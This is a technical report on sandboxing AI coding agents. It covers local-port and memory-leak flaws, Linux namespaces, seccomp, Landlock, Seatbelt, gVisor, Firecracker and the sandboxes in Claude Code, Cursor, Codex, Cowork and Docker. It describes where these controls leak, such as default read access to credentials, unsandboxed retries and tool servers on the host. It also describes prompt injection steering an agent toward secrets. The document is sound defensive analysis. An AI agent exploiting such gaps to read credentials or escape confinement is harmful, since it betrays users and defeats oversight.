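Agents now also run in build systems, where they review proposed changes and repair failing tests. Such an agent may read text from strangers who propose changes while running on a machine that holds the build's credentials, so prompt injection is a particular concern. Many build machines let build steps run as root, which bypasses most of Linux's limits on inspecting processes.

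### Connections within one machine

A process can also expose data by answering requests. An agent program and an editor extension run as separate processes, so they need a way to exchange information, such as which file the developer has open. Often one listens on a port, a numbered address for network connections, and the other connects to it.

A service that accepts connections only from its own machine keeps other computers out. Any program on that machine can still try to connect, even one running under another account, because ports have no permission bits. That includes the browser, which runs code from every website the developer visits.

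Claude Code's extensions for code editors had a flaw of this kind, listed as CVE-2025-52882 in the public catalogue of software flaws. The extensions opened a local port and accepted any connection without checking its source. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) explains that a malicious website could therefore connect to the extension as soon as the user visited the site. In Visual Studio Code and editors based on it, the attacker could read files, see which files were open and see what text the user had selected, according to *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The attacker could also run code in some cases, which SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-52882* limits to users who had a Jupyter notebook (a document containing runnable code) open and accepted a malicious prompt.

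SentinelOne dates Anthropic's fix to 13 June 2025, and Anthropic published its advisory ten days later. From version 1.0.24, the Visual Studio Code extension requires a secret token from anything that connects. It stores the token in a local file, which Claude Code reads to connect. A website can't read files on the laptop, so it can't get the token. A malicious program running under the developer's account could presumably read the file and connect.

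Datadog Security Labs describes a similar but more severe flaw in MCP Inspector, Anthropic's program for testing connections between agents and outside tools. The flaw let a website run code on the developer's machine until Anthropic fixed it in June 2025. Datadog also mentions tool servers that accept connections from the whole local network, which exposes them to anyone on the same office or café Wi-Fi.

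On Linux and macOS, programs can communicate through a socket file instead of a port. The kernel applies file permissions to the socket, so its owner can exclude other accounts. Websites normally can't connect to it either. Programs running under the owner's account can still use it unless the service requires authentication.

### A memory leak in a model server

Some people run the model on their own hardware, often to keep conversations away from outside companies. The model server then holds everything the agent program sends it. If several people share the server, its process memory can contain all their conversations.

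Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, had a flaw that could expose its process memory to attackers without a login. When it processed a model file, it could read past the end of the memory set aside for the file and copy whatever came next. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) lists what might leak: environment variables, API keys (credentials for online services), the standing instructions given to models, and the conversations of other people using the server at the time. Cyera, the security company that named the flaw Bleeding Llama, estimated that more than 300,000 servers were vulnerable, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak*.

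*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that Ollama released the fix in version 0.17.1 on 25 February 2026 and that Cyera disclosed the flaw on 5 May. Users had about ten weeks to update before the details became public, but anyone who updates only after a security warning would have stayed vulnerable for that whole period.

The kernel's rules on inspecting other processes could not have stopped this leak, because Ollama read its own memory, which those rules allow, and exposed the contents. Running the server under a separate account would have helped only by keeping unrelated secrets out of that process. Blocking access from the internet would have kept out most strangers, but not a malicious program on the same machine. Servers that use graphics cards also keep data in the cards' memory, which can leak in other ways.

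### Giving each process less

The simplest way to protect a token from an installation script is to keep it out of the script's environment variables. According to OpenAI, Codex users can choose whether commands receive all of the shell's variables, a small core set or none, and can then add the ones they need. Codex can also filter out variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, which is easier than writing an allowlist of permitted variables but less reliable. The filter misses a database address stored in DATABASE_URL, even if the address includes a password, while an allowlist excludes it by default.

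Filtering may also protect less if the agent program receives every variable and filters only what it passes to commands, because the full set remains in its own environment. On Linux, a command running under the same account may be able to read that environment unless the agent program protects itself or the sandbox hides other processes. Bernstein, a program that coordinates several agents, filters the variables before it starts each agent program, so database passwords and cloud keys stay out of the agent's environment unless the user adds them. Most agents still receive a key for their own model service because they can't work without one. Filtering variables also doesn't protect credentials in files, which the agent can open directly.

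Another option is to remove the secrets before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while a set-up script installs the project's dependencies, then removes them before the agent begins work. A malicious dependency could still read them during set-up, and a script that writes a password to a file could leave it there for the agent to read. This approach also doesn't suit tasks in which the agent has to log in to something. For those, either the agent needs the credential or a program outside the sandbox has to use it on the agent's behalf.

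Short-lived tokens limit how long a secret is useful to someone who reads it. GitHub issues each build job a temporary token that expires when the job ends, so a person who found one in the tj-actions logs the next day could not have used it. The npm tokens and personal GitHub tokens in the same logs could remain valid for much longer, which is why CISA's advice to replace them was urgent. But an automated attacker can use a stolen token within seconds, and expiry doesn't undo the theft of data already copied. If the agent program uses a long-lived login to obtain each new token, an attacker who steals that login can obtain new tokens too.

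Giving each agent its own user account limits access between processes more directly. If the two agents on the laptop had their own user IDs, as Android apps do, neither could read the other's memory, environment variables or private files unless it could act as root. On Linux, each could still see the other's command line by default, and both could still connect to local ports. The developer would also have to give both accounts access to the project folder, including any passwords in it.

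Running an agent under a separate account doesn't isolate it from the code it runs, so a package's installation script could still read the agent's login credentials. Giving every command its own account would solve this in principle, but it would be a lot of work for an agent that runs hundreds of commands in a single turn.

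## How the operating system narrows what an agent can see

An operating system can restrict a command that runs under the developer's account, which avoids the work of giving every command its own account. Linux can hide the developer's other files, programs and connections from the command, and it can refuse particular requests. macOS relies mainly on refusing requests. Containers and the sandboxes built into coding agents combine these mechanisms. Whether they protect the credentials in the home directory depends largely on how much of the disk they let a command read.

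### Four kinds of namespace

Processes on a Linux machine normally share one tree of files, one list of processes and one set of network connections. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of one of these. Any process the group starts normally belongs to the same namespace, so a command can't leave it just by launching a second program.

A mount namespace controls which files a process can see. The program that sets up the sandbox can start with an empty folder tree and mount (attach) only the parts of the disk that the command needs, each as read-only or writable. If it leaves out the home directory, a command that tries to open the cloud credential stored there gets the same error as if the file didn't exist.

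A process namespace hides outside programs from the processes inside it. The processes inside have their own numbering, and programs use these numbers to ask the kernel to inspect or stop a process, so a process inside can't refer to one outside. Linux also publishes details of running processes as files in a special folder, /proc, so the sandbox has to mount a fresh version that lists only its own processes. Without the files for outside processes, an agent can't read the environment variables that an agent outside the sandbox started with, which Yama alone would allow. Programs outside can still list the processes inside.

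A network namespace has its own network devices, addresses and ports. A new one has no connection to anything else, so a command inside it can't reach the internet or the ports that an editor extension opens on the laptop. Socket files are an exception, because the kernel finds them through the file tree. If the mount namespace includes a socket file, a command can usually connect to the program listening on it. Anthropic warns that a command with access to the socket file of Docker, a popular program for running containers, effectively has access to the host.

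The kernel translates user IDs inside a user namespace into IDs on the host. According to the *Run Modes* documentation for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a sandboxed command on Linux has user ID 0, the number for root, but only inside the namespace. This lets it mount folders and create the other namespaces, which normally requires real root access. When the command opens one of the developer's files, the kernel still applies the permissions of the developer's account.

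User namespaces let an ordinary program build a sandbox without an administrator's help. They also let ordinary programs use parts of the kernel that were once reserved for root and may contain flaws, so some versions of Linux restrict user namespaces. By default, Ubuntu 24.04 and later prevent bubblewrap, the tool behind Claude Code's Linux sandbox, from creating them. According to Anthropic, an administrator has to add an exception to allow it.

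### Filters, file rules and resource limits

Seccomp is a Linux feature that filters system calls. Once a process has a filter, the kernel checks each of its system calls and either allows the call, returns an error or ends the process. The process can't remove the filter, and any process it starts inherits it. A filter can block whole kinds of action, such as attaching to other processes or opening network connections.

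The filter can't protect one particular file, though, because a program opening a file gives the kernel the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read what is stored there. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, cite this limit as a reason hiding files was harder for Cursor on Linux than on macOS.

Landlock, part of Linux since 2021, can limit which files and folders a process can access. The process gives the kernel a list of folders and what it may do in each, and the kernel refuses other access to that process and any process it starts. These processes can add restrictions later but can't remove any. Landlock doesn't need root access or a namespace. It doesn't hide files, so a command can still find out that the cloud credential exists, but trying to open the credential gives an error.

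Several agent sandboxes use Landlock. OpenShell uses it to make some paths read-only and others writable, according to NVIDIA's *About Sandboxes*. Cursor combines Landlock with seccomp. If a user lists project files that the agent shouldn't see, Cursor covers them with locked copies that commands can't read or change. Finding those files is the slowest part of its Linux sandbox. Codex also used Landlock and seccomp when Willison (2025) described it in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*. It now uses bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback for compatibility, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*.

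Resource limits cap how much memory and processor time a group of processes can use, and how many processes the group can contain. Linux applies them through a feature called control groups. These limits don't hide any data, but they can stop a runaway test suite from freezing the laptop. Bubblewrap doesn't set them itself.

### How a container combines them

Docker and similar programs apply most of these mechanisms at once to a group of processes, called a container. The container's files come from an image, which is a package with its own copies of system programs and libraries, plus any folders the user shares. The container has its own process list and network. A seccomp filter blocks some risky system calls, and the user can set resource limits. Docker doesn't use a separate user namespace by default, so root inside the container is also root on the host, although Docker removes most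 of its special powers.

Processes in a container use the host's kernel to open files and request memory, so the container doesn't need to start a second operating system. Its image contains programs and libraries, and each of its processes is an ordinary process on the host for which the kernel keeps a separate set of namespaces. Containers therefore start quickly, but some information about the host stays visible inside them. For example, a process in a Docker container can usually read the host's kernel version and total memory. A flaw in the kernel could also let code in the container take over the host.

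Docker says its containers share the user's kernel, while its sandboxes for coding agents are small virtual machines, each with its own kernel. On macOS and Windows, Docker ordinarily runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine too, so the containers share the virtual machine's kernel, not the laptop's.

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, compared 14 sandbox products for the company Pillar Security. They conclude that containers aren't security boundaries because they share a kernel. That seems too strong for a developer whose main worry is prompt injection. An agent that follows an injected instruction to look for passwords would still need a flaw or a set-up mistake to get out of its container. The argument is stronger for a company that runs code from many customers on one machine, since one flaw could expose all of them. Cohen and Fogel also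 point out that anything the user mounts into a sandbox is exposed inside it, which is also true of virtual machines.

### The laptop under bubblewrap

Bubblewrap runs a single command in its own set of namespaces. It doesn't need a container image because it can mount folders from the laptop itself. The developer could use it for every command the agent runs, mounting the system's programs and libraries read-only and the project folder writable, and giving each command its own process list and network.

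| What is on the laptop | What a command can reach | Which rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Project folder | All of it, including any passwords | The mount namespace includes it |
| System programs and libraries | All of them, but only for reading | The mount namespace includes them as read-only |
| Cloud credential in the home directory | Nothing | The mount namespace leaves out the home directory |
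| Browser's files | Nothing | The same |
| Second agent's workspace, transcripts and login | Nothing | The same |
| Memory and variables of the browser and second agent | Nothing | The process namespace and a fresh /proc hide them |
| Internet and the laptop's local ports | Nothing | The network namespace has no connection to them |
| Socket files of other programs | Nothing | The mount namespace leaves them out |
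| Code-hosting token in an environment variable | The token | None |

The token remains because namespaces don't affect environment variables. Bubblewrap passes them on to the command unless the developer tells it to remove them.

Many developers would find this set-up awkward. They often keep compilers, package caches and other tools in the home directory, so commands that used to work would fail. The agent also couldn't download libraries. Betts and colleagues found that even basic test and build steps often need unexpected privileges, and that a naive sandbox would block them.

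A more convenient set-up mounts the whole disk read-only and makes only the project folder writable. Builds can then find their tools, and a mistaken command can't delete the developer's photos. But the command still runs under the developer's account, so it can again read and copy the cloud credential, the browser's files and the second agent's transcripts.

### macOS and WebAssembly

macOS has no direct equivalent of these namespaces. Agents on macOS commonly use Seatbelt, which checks a process's requests against a profile, a set of rules about files, connections and other resources. The profile also applies to everything the process starts. Files outside the permitted folders still exist for the process, but the kernel refuses to open them.

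Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, meaning that it discourages developers from using Seatbelt. Betts and colleagues report that Chrome still uses it. They considered three alternatives for Cursor. Apple's App Sandbox, designed for its app store, would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Containers would have run only Linux programs, and virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory. Makers of agents for macOS therefore depend on a mechanism that Apple could withdraw, though Apple has kept it working for the ten years since.

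Unlike a sandbox built from mounts, Seatbelt checks each request as it happens, so a rule can cover files that don't exist yet. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes this difference in the company's sandbox runtime, the open-source package on which Claude Code's sandbox is built. The runtime blocks changes to certain files that could later cause code to run outside the sandbox, such as scripts that git runs automatically. On macOS, the block also covers such files in projects that the agent downloads during the session. On Linux, the runtime lists the files to block at launch, so it doesn't cover any that the session creates later.

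WebAssembly, a format for compiled code originally designed for browsers, restricts programs in another way. A program called a runtime executes the code, which can't make system calls. The code has its own block of memory and can otherwise use only the functions the runtime provides, so it can't open files unless the runtime provides a function for that. A runtime outside the browser can give a program access to only one folder. This suits small tools that an agent might write or download. It is less practical for a whole coding session, because most of the shells, compilers and package managers that agents use aren't compiled to WebAssembly. A flaw in the runtime could also let a program escape these restrictions.

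### Claude Code's sandbox

When a user turns on the sandbox in Claude Code, the program runs shell commands under Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux. Their limits also apply to every process a command starts, including a library's installation script.

By default, Anthropic allows these commands to write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any other folders the user has added. Even in those folders, Claude Code protects its own settings, certain start-up files for the shell and the scripts that git runs automatically. Otherwise, a command could change one of these files to make code run later outside the sandbox.

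Network traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections. On Linux, the command's network namespace has no other route out. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks all other connections by default. The proxy checks the name of the requested site against an allowlist that starts empty, and Claude Code usually asks the user when a command needs a new site. Programs that don't use the proxy settings, including most database clients, can't connect even to a permitted site. Data can still leak through a permitted site, since the site may accept data from anyone.

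According to Anthropic's current documentation, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default read the entire computer, including credential files, except for certain denied directories. Cohen and Fogel instead list reading as limited to the working folder. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which announced the sandbox in October 2025, says that a compromised Claude Code can't steal a user's SSH keys, but it also describes a rule that blocks only changes outside the working folder.

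The claim about SSH keys may have relied on the network limit, which can stop a command from sending a key to an attacker's server. But if a command prints a key, the key still goes from the laptop to the model server.

Claude Code users can restrict what commands can read. One setting blocks sandboxed commands from reading the home directory and other folders that hold user files, apart from the working folders and a few other paths. Another blocks access to credential files and removes environment variables, but only those that the user or an administrator has named, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect.

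Claude Code can also replace a credential with a placeholder, much as Codex does for remote commands, and have the proxy insert the real value. The proxy must decrypt the command's requests to do this, which requires an experimental setting. On macOS, placeholders work for credentials in environment variables but not in files, so Claude Code blocks those files instead.

### What the sandbox doesn't cover

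Claude Code's own tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run inside the agent program, outside the sandbox. Hooks and local tool servers also run outside the sandbox, as separate processes with all of the user's access. Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session, and local tool servers connect the agent to other programs and services.

Even if the developer blocks sandboxed commands from reading the cloud credential, the built-in tool for reading files may still open it. Similarly, the network allowlist for commands doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. It advises users to add a separate permission rule for any path Claude should never access.

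The agent program enforces those permission rules itself. This is less risky for a tool that only reads files than for a shell command, which can run any code. But if an attacker takes control of the agent program, its checks no longer help. Pirch and colleagues found a similar weakness in all four agents they studied, which processed input and controlled file access at the same privilege level.

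Shell commands can also run without the sandbox. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user first, unless the user has already created a rule allowing that command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user could lead Claude Code to run a command unsandboxed. If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Users can change both defaults, and employers can enforce the stricter settings.

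The user has to run all of Claude Code inside a sandbox to put the built-in tools, hooks and tool servers behind the same boundary as shell commands. That sandbox can be Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic says the sandbox for shell commands is not enough on its own for fully unattended work.

A drawback of enclosing the whole agent program in a sandbox is that the commands it runs may be able to reach its login, its settings and its connection to the model server, since the program usually needs these inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs in the document's example container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

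A user can run the sandbox for shell commands inside a container, but an ordinary container doesn't allow bubblewrap to mount a fresh /proc. Claude Code then needs a weaker setting that uses the container's existing /proc, so the command can read information about the container's other processes.

### How other coding agents compare

The table compares the defaults for shell commands on the user's own computer, based on the companies' documentation. The entries for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, come from Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*.

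| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes, in the recommended mode | No |
| Reading | Nearly the whole computer | Files outside the workspace too | Files outside the workspace too | Most files on macOS; only the workspace in a container |
| Writing | Workspace and a temporary folder | Workspace and temporary folders | Workspace and temporary folders | Workspace |
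| Network | New sites usually need approval | Off | An allowlist that includes common sites for developers | Open on macOS |
| If the sandbox can't start | Runs commands without it | Refuses commands on macOS if it can't enforce the limits; may use a fallback on Linux | Asks for approval on Linux | Google's guide doesn't say |

Gemini CLI also has a separate sandbox for individual tools. Google explains how to turn it off but doesn't say whether it is on by default.

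All four agents restrict writing more tightly than reading, at least in some configurations. The code editor Zed does the same, letting its agent's sandboxed commands read most of the file system. This approach prevents much of the accidental damage an agent might do and keeps most builds working, but it does little to keep files in the home directory confidential.

Cohen and Fogel list credential exposure through full read access as a known problem in Cursor from November 2025. Cursor added a setting that limits reading to the workspace on 1 October 2026, but full read access remains the default. With the default setting, the folder that holds the user's SSH keys is always readable, according to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*. With the new setting, sandboxed commands can read only the list of known servers in that folder. The new setting also covers the agent's own file reads and searches,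 so it avoids part of the gap in Claude Code's sandbox. Codex users can define a profile that limits reading to the workspace and the system folders that common tools need. These profiles don't apply to tool servers, which have separate controls.

The agents also differ in what they do when the operating system can't enforce a sandbox. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen limits, so the user finds out that protection is missing. Cursor asks for approval if the Linux kernel lacks the necessary features, according to its July 2026 documentation. Claude Code's default is the most convenient, but also makes it easiest to work without a sandbox by mistake.

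On Windows, Codex can run commands under separate accounts with fewer privileges and add firewall rules. Its sandbox uses the ordinary rule that one account can't read another's private files. To sandbox commands on Windows, Claude Code users need a container, a virtual machine or WSL2, which runs Linux within Windows.

### Sandboxes and approval prompts

Claude Code could originally read files freely but had to ask before writing files, running commands or using the network. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed that users were tiring of the approval prompts, about 93% of which they approved. With the sandbox on, Claude Code can run most confined commands without asking. In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced permission prompts by 84%. Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents at Cursor stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

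These are the companies' own figures, and none of them measures how much harm the sandboxes prevented. The 84% reduction in prompts is partly a result of the design, because the agent program doesn't prompt for most commands it confines. Removing prompts does not by itself protect anyone. A better test would run the same attacks with and without the sandbox and compare how much data got out.

The figures support the case that sandboxes are convenient, which matters for safety if the alternative is a prompt that nobody reads. But fewer prompts also give developers fewer chances to object. With automatic approval on and the default read rules in place, a sandboxed command can copy the cloud credential into the project folder without a prompt or a kernel rule to stop it. A developer who turns on the sandbox to avoid interruptions should therefore first restrict what sandboxed commands can read.

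## Sandboxes with their own kernel

Bubblewrap, Seatbelt and containers rely on the host's kernel, so one serious flaw in that kernel could let a command bypass every limit. Virtual machines and gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, put a second kernel between the command and the host. This makes escape harder, but the developer still has to decide which files to share with the agent.

### Opening a file in three designs

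When an agent in a plain container runs a test that opens a file in the project folder, the request goes straight to the host's kernel. The kernel applies the container's filter, finds the file in the container's mount namespace, checks the permissions and opens it. A malicious test needs only one exploitable flaw in the kernel code it can still reach to get past these controls. Filters can restrict access to that code only so far before they break ordinary software. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier finding that a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224 system calls.

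gVisor intercepts the request and passes it to the Sentry, a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. The Sentry has its own version of Linux's system calls, written in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. It can answer many requests without the host. When a program asks for its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in a list it keeps. But the project file is on the host's disk, so opening it takes more steps:

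1. When the sandbox starts, a helper program outside it, called the Gofer, gives the Sentry access to the folders the developer has shared.
2. When the test asks for the file, the Sentry checks the request and makes a request of its own to the host's kernel.
3. The host's kernel opens the file if it is in one of the shared folders.
4. The Sentry reads the file and passes the contents to the test.

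Until 2023, the Gofer opened every such file, and a filter stopped the Sentry from opening any. The new arrangement is faster, but relies less on the filter and more on Linux's separation of file systems (gVisor, 2023). Users can still choose the old arrangement.

To reach the host, an attacker would have to take over the Sentry and then exploit the host's kernel through the few system calls the Sentry can make. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu et al., 2019) found that the Sentry then offered programs 211 system calls but used only 55 of the host's. The Sentry shares no code with Linux, according to gVisor's developers, so a flaw in Linux is unlikely to exist in the Sentry as well.

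In a virtual machine, the request goes to the guest's kernel, the one inside the virtual machine. This is usually a full copy of Linux, and it reads the file from a simulated disk. The hypervisor turns that into a read from the host file that holds the disk's contents. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel controls the virtual machine but not the host. To reach the host, they would need a flaw in the hypervisor or, if the developer shares host folders with the guest, in the service that shares them.

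gVisor's own documentation calls virtual machines the "gold standard" for isolating programs. But gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system safer, because the code that simulates a device can be more complex than a simple system call. The project has an interest in this comparison, but Amazon's engineers had the same concern about devices when they designed Firecracker.

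### Firecracker and its few devices

A general-purpose virtual machine can simulate most of the hardware in a real computer, such as sound cards and USB ports. The code that simulates each device runs on the host and processes whatever the guest sends it, so a flaw in that code could let an attacker escape the virtual machine. QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, supports more than 40 devices and has over 1.4 million lines of code.

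Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda, a cloud service that runs short programs for many customers on shared machines. It simulates a network card, a disk, a text console and part of a keyboard controller, in about 50,000 lines of code. An agent loses little by going without other devices, such as a sound card, which a test suite rarely needs. Firecracker also depends on KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, which adds about 120,000 lines.

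Firecracker gives the guest a simulated disk instead of sharing the host's folders. Agache and colleagues chose this because file systems are large and complex, and a simulated disk leaves most of the file system work to the guest's kernel. Desktop products for agents often share a live project folder so that the user sees changes at once. They presumably lose some of this protection, because the guest's file requests then reach more code on the host.

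Before the guest starts, a program called the jailer puts each Firecracker process in a sandbox with separate namespaces, a nearly empty folder tree and a filter that allows 24 system calls. An attacker who broke out of the guest through the simulated disk would still be inside this sandbox, but a flaw in KVM could let them compromise the host's kernel directly.

### Speed and compatibility

In 2020, Agache and colleagues reported that Firecracker could start a virtual machine and begin running the customer's code in less than 125 milliseconds. Each machine used about 3 MB of memory beyond the guest's own, compared with about 131 MB for QEMU. The start-up time depended on a pared-down guest kernel, as Ubuntu's standard kernel added 900 milliseconds. Firecracker's *Secure and fast microVMs for serverless computing* still lists 125 milliseconds and less than 5 MiB, along with a rate of up to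 150 new virtual machines a second on one host.

gVisor has changed more. In 2019, Young and colleagues found that opening and closing a file in a folder outside the Sentry took 216 times as long as in an ordinary container. Simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long, small file reads 11 times and large downloads 2.8 times. The worst of these delays was still only about half a millisecond per file, but a build that opened 10,000 files would have spent about five seconds on it.

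These figures are out of date because gVisor has since replaced its default ways of intercepting calls and opening files. When it introduced the new way of opening files in 2023, a test that repeatedly looked up a file's details ran more than twice as fast, and a set of more realistic workloads took 12% less time. gVisor's *Performance Guide* says that gVisor doesn't slow calculations or ordinary memory access, because the program's code runs directly on the processor. Most of the guide's charts come from tests that used an older, slower way of intercepting calls, so they don't show current speeds.

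*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, gives more recent figures. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads roughly 20 to 40% slower. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the difference. They might notice it more when a coding agent compiles a large project, because that opens many small files.

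Compatibility was once a more serious drawback. A program can use a Linux feature in gVisor only if the Sentry implements it, and in 2019 about a third of Linux's system calls were missing. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that Tencent now runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. Its engineers compared gVisor with ordinary containers more than 74,000 times, fixed problems they found and say they have essentially closed the compatibility gap. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran OpenClaw, two other agents and a web browser in gVisor. They let OpenClaw run as root in the sandbox, which did not give it root access to the host.

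### claude.ai's containers

Code that Claude runs in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, for example to analyse a spreadsheet, executes in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Each session has its own temporary file system. The code can't open files on the user's computer, so an agent that follows a malicious instruction has much less to steal than one on a laptop. The agent is also less useful for programming because it has no lasting workspace.

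The main danger in this design is that one customer's code could reach another customer's data or Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic considered gVisor well tested, so before launch it focused most of its security work on the newer parts its engineers had built around gVisor: network settings, logins between internal services and the software that manages the containers.

Cloud companies that run code for other firms' agents isolate that code in different ways. According to InfoQ (2026), Google uses gVisor, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon use small virtual machines, and Cloudflare uses containers, with a lighter method for small jobs.

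### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork works with files on the user's own computer. Because it is for office work, many of its users can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic chose a boundary that doesn't depend on their approval. The first version ran the whole agent in a Linux virtual machine, using the hypervisors built into macOS and Windows.

Cowork shares the workspace folder the user chooses and Claude's settings folder with the virtual machine. Nothing else on the host's disk is visible inside the virtual machine. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, and the virtual machine receives a token for that session with fewer permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login. A compromised agent can still read and damage the workspace.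 Anthropic also later fixed a leak through a website that Cowork was allowed to contact.

In Cowork's first version, no program outside the virtual machine could make exceptions to the sandbox, unlike in Claude Code, where the agent program can run commands unsandboxed. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent didn't start either, and the user had nothing to help them find the problem.

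Anthropic therefore moved the agent program to the host and kept the code that Claude runs in the virtual machine. If the virtual machine crashes, Claude can still respond and help fix it. Anthropic says the change had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts the code's access to files and the network. That seems right for a malicious package the agent installs, which is still confined. But the agent program now runs outside the virtual machine, so an attacker who took control of it through a flaw could presumably reach more of the user's computer.

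Anthropic also moved local tool servers to the host. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit and tended to break when the machine was updated, and some had to work with programs on the host, such as databases. Cowork now treats them like any other software the user installs, and a company's administrators can decide which ones to allow. Moving them probably weakens the boundary more than moving the agent program did. If a local tool server can read the whole home directory, a prompt injection could cause Claude to use it to open files that the virtual machine was meant to hide.

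### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in its own small virtual machine on the developer's computer. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the agent can act as root inside the virtual machine because the hypervisor isolates it from the host. Each virtual machine also has its own copy of Docker's container software, so the agent can build and run containers without access to the host's Docker socket file.

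The developer can give the agent a project in three ways:

| Way of sharing | What the agent can read | What the agent can change on the host |
|---|---|---|
| No shared project | Files inside the virtual machine | Nothing in the project |
| Direct | The project folder | Anything in the project folder, immediately |
| Clone | The project folder, including files that git ignores | Nothing in the project; the developer fetches the agent's changes |

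Clone mode prevents unwanted changes but doesn't hide secrets. Docker warns that an agent can still read a file of passwords in the project folder, even if git ignores the file. With direct sharing, the agent can also read and change a file elsewhere on the disk if the project contains a hard link to it, which is an extra name for the same file.

Docker keeps the key for the model service on the host, where a proxy adds it to the agent's requests. The proxy also blocks connections to sites that the network policy doesn't allow.

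SSH keys also stay on the host, but by default any process in the virtual machine can use them to log in or sign data. A malicious package couldn't steal the keys, but while the sandbox was running it might be able to log in to the company's servers if the network policy allowed the connection. As in Cowork, local tool servers run on the host, so the virtual machine doesn't confine them.

### The laptop in five set-ups

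The table shows what a command run by the agent could reach on the example laptop, assuming the laptop runs Linux. The operating-system sandbox is Claude Code's, with its default settings. In the container, gVisor and virtual machine cases, the whole agent runs inside the sandbox, and the developer shares only the project folder with it.

| | Files | Other processes | Environment variables | Kernel that receives system calls | Network |
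|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | Everything the developer's account can read | Visible, with some limits on reading their memory | All the terminal's variables, including the code-hosting token | The host's | The internet and the laptop's local ports |
| Operating-system sandbox | Nearly everything for reading; mainly the project for writing | Hidden | The same as with no sandbox | The host's | Approved sites, through a proxy |
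| Container | The project and the container's own files | Only those in the container | Only those the developer passes in | The host's | Usually the internet, unless the developer blocks it |
| gVisor | The same as in a container | Only those in the sandbox | Only those the developer passes in | The Sentry | The same as in a container |
| Virtual machine | The project and the virtual machine's own files | Only those in the virtual machine | Only those the developer passes in | The guest's | Depends on the product; Docker Sandboxes allows only sites its policy permits |

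A container, gVisor or a virtual machine would hide the cloud credential, the browser's files and the second agent from the command. gVisor and a virtual machine also run the command on a separate kernel, which adds protection against code that attacks the host's kernel.

However, if the developer shares the whole home directory with a virtual machine because some tools need it, the agent can read the cloud credential there. A single rule in Claude Code's sandbox could block that access.

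### What survives between sessions

A sandbox can separate an agent from the host and still carry data from one session to the next. This can happen when someone reuses a running machine, attaches storage that outlasts it, or saves a copy of its memory.

Providers reuse machines because starting a new one for every request takes time. Lambda keeps a virtual machine for up to 12 hours and uses it for many runs of the same customer's program. Agache and colleagues show this with a counter that keeps rising from run to run because its value stays in memory. A password can stay in memory too, but Lambda never gives the machine to a different program. A service that gave one sandbox to several users in turn would not have this protection. *Readie* (2026), which proposes a faster sandbox for agents, warns that letting different requests share live memory can weaken the isolation between them.

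Providers can also keep a pool of ready machines that nobody has used yet. Google Cloud says its gVisor-based service can use such a pool to hand out 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster of servers, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds. A new sandbox from the pool shouldn't contain an earlier user's data, but Google's service can also reuse existing sandboxes.

Storage is easier for users to check. In Docker Sandboxes, files inside a virtual machine survive restarts until the developer deletes the sandbox. A malicious package that changes a start-up file there may run again the next day. Deleting the sandbox removes those files, but not anything the agent wrote to a directly shared project folder. Docker advises developers to review the agent's changes in that folder as they would a stranger's, because some files run code when the developer builds the project or opens it in an editor.

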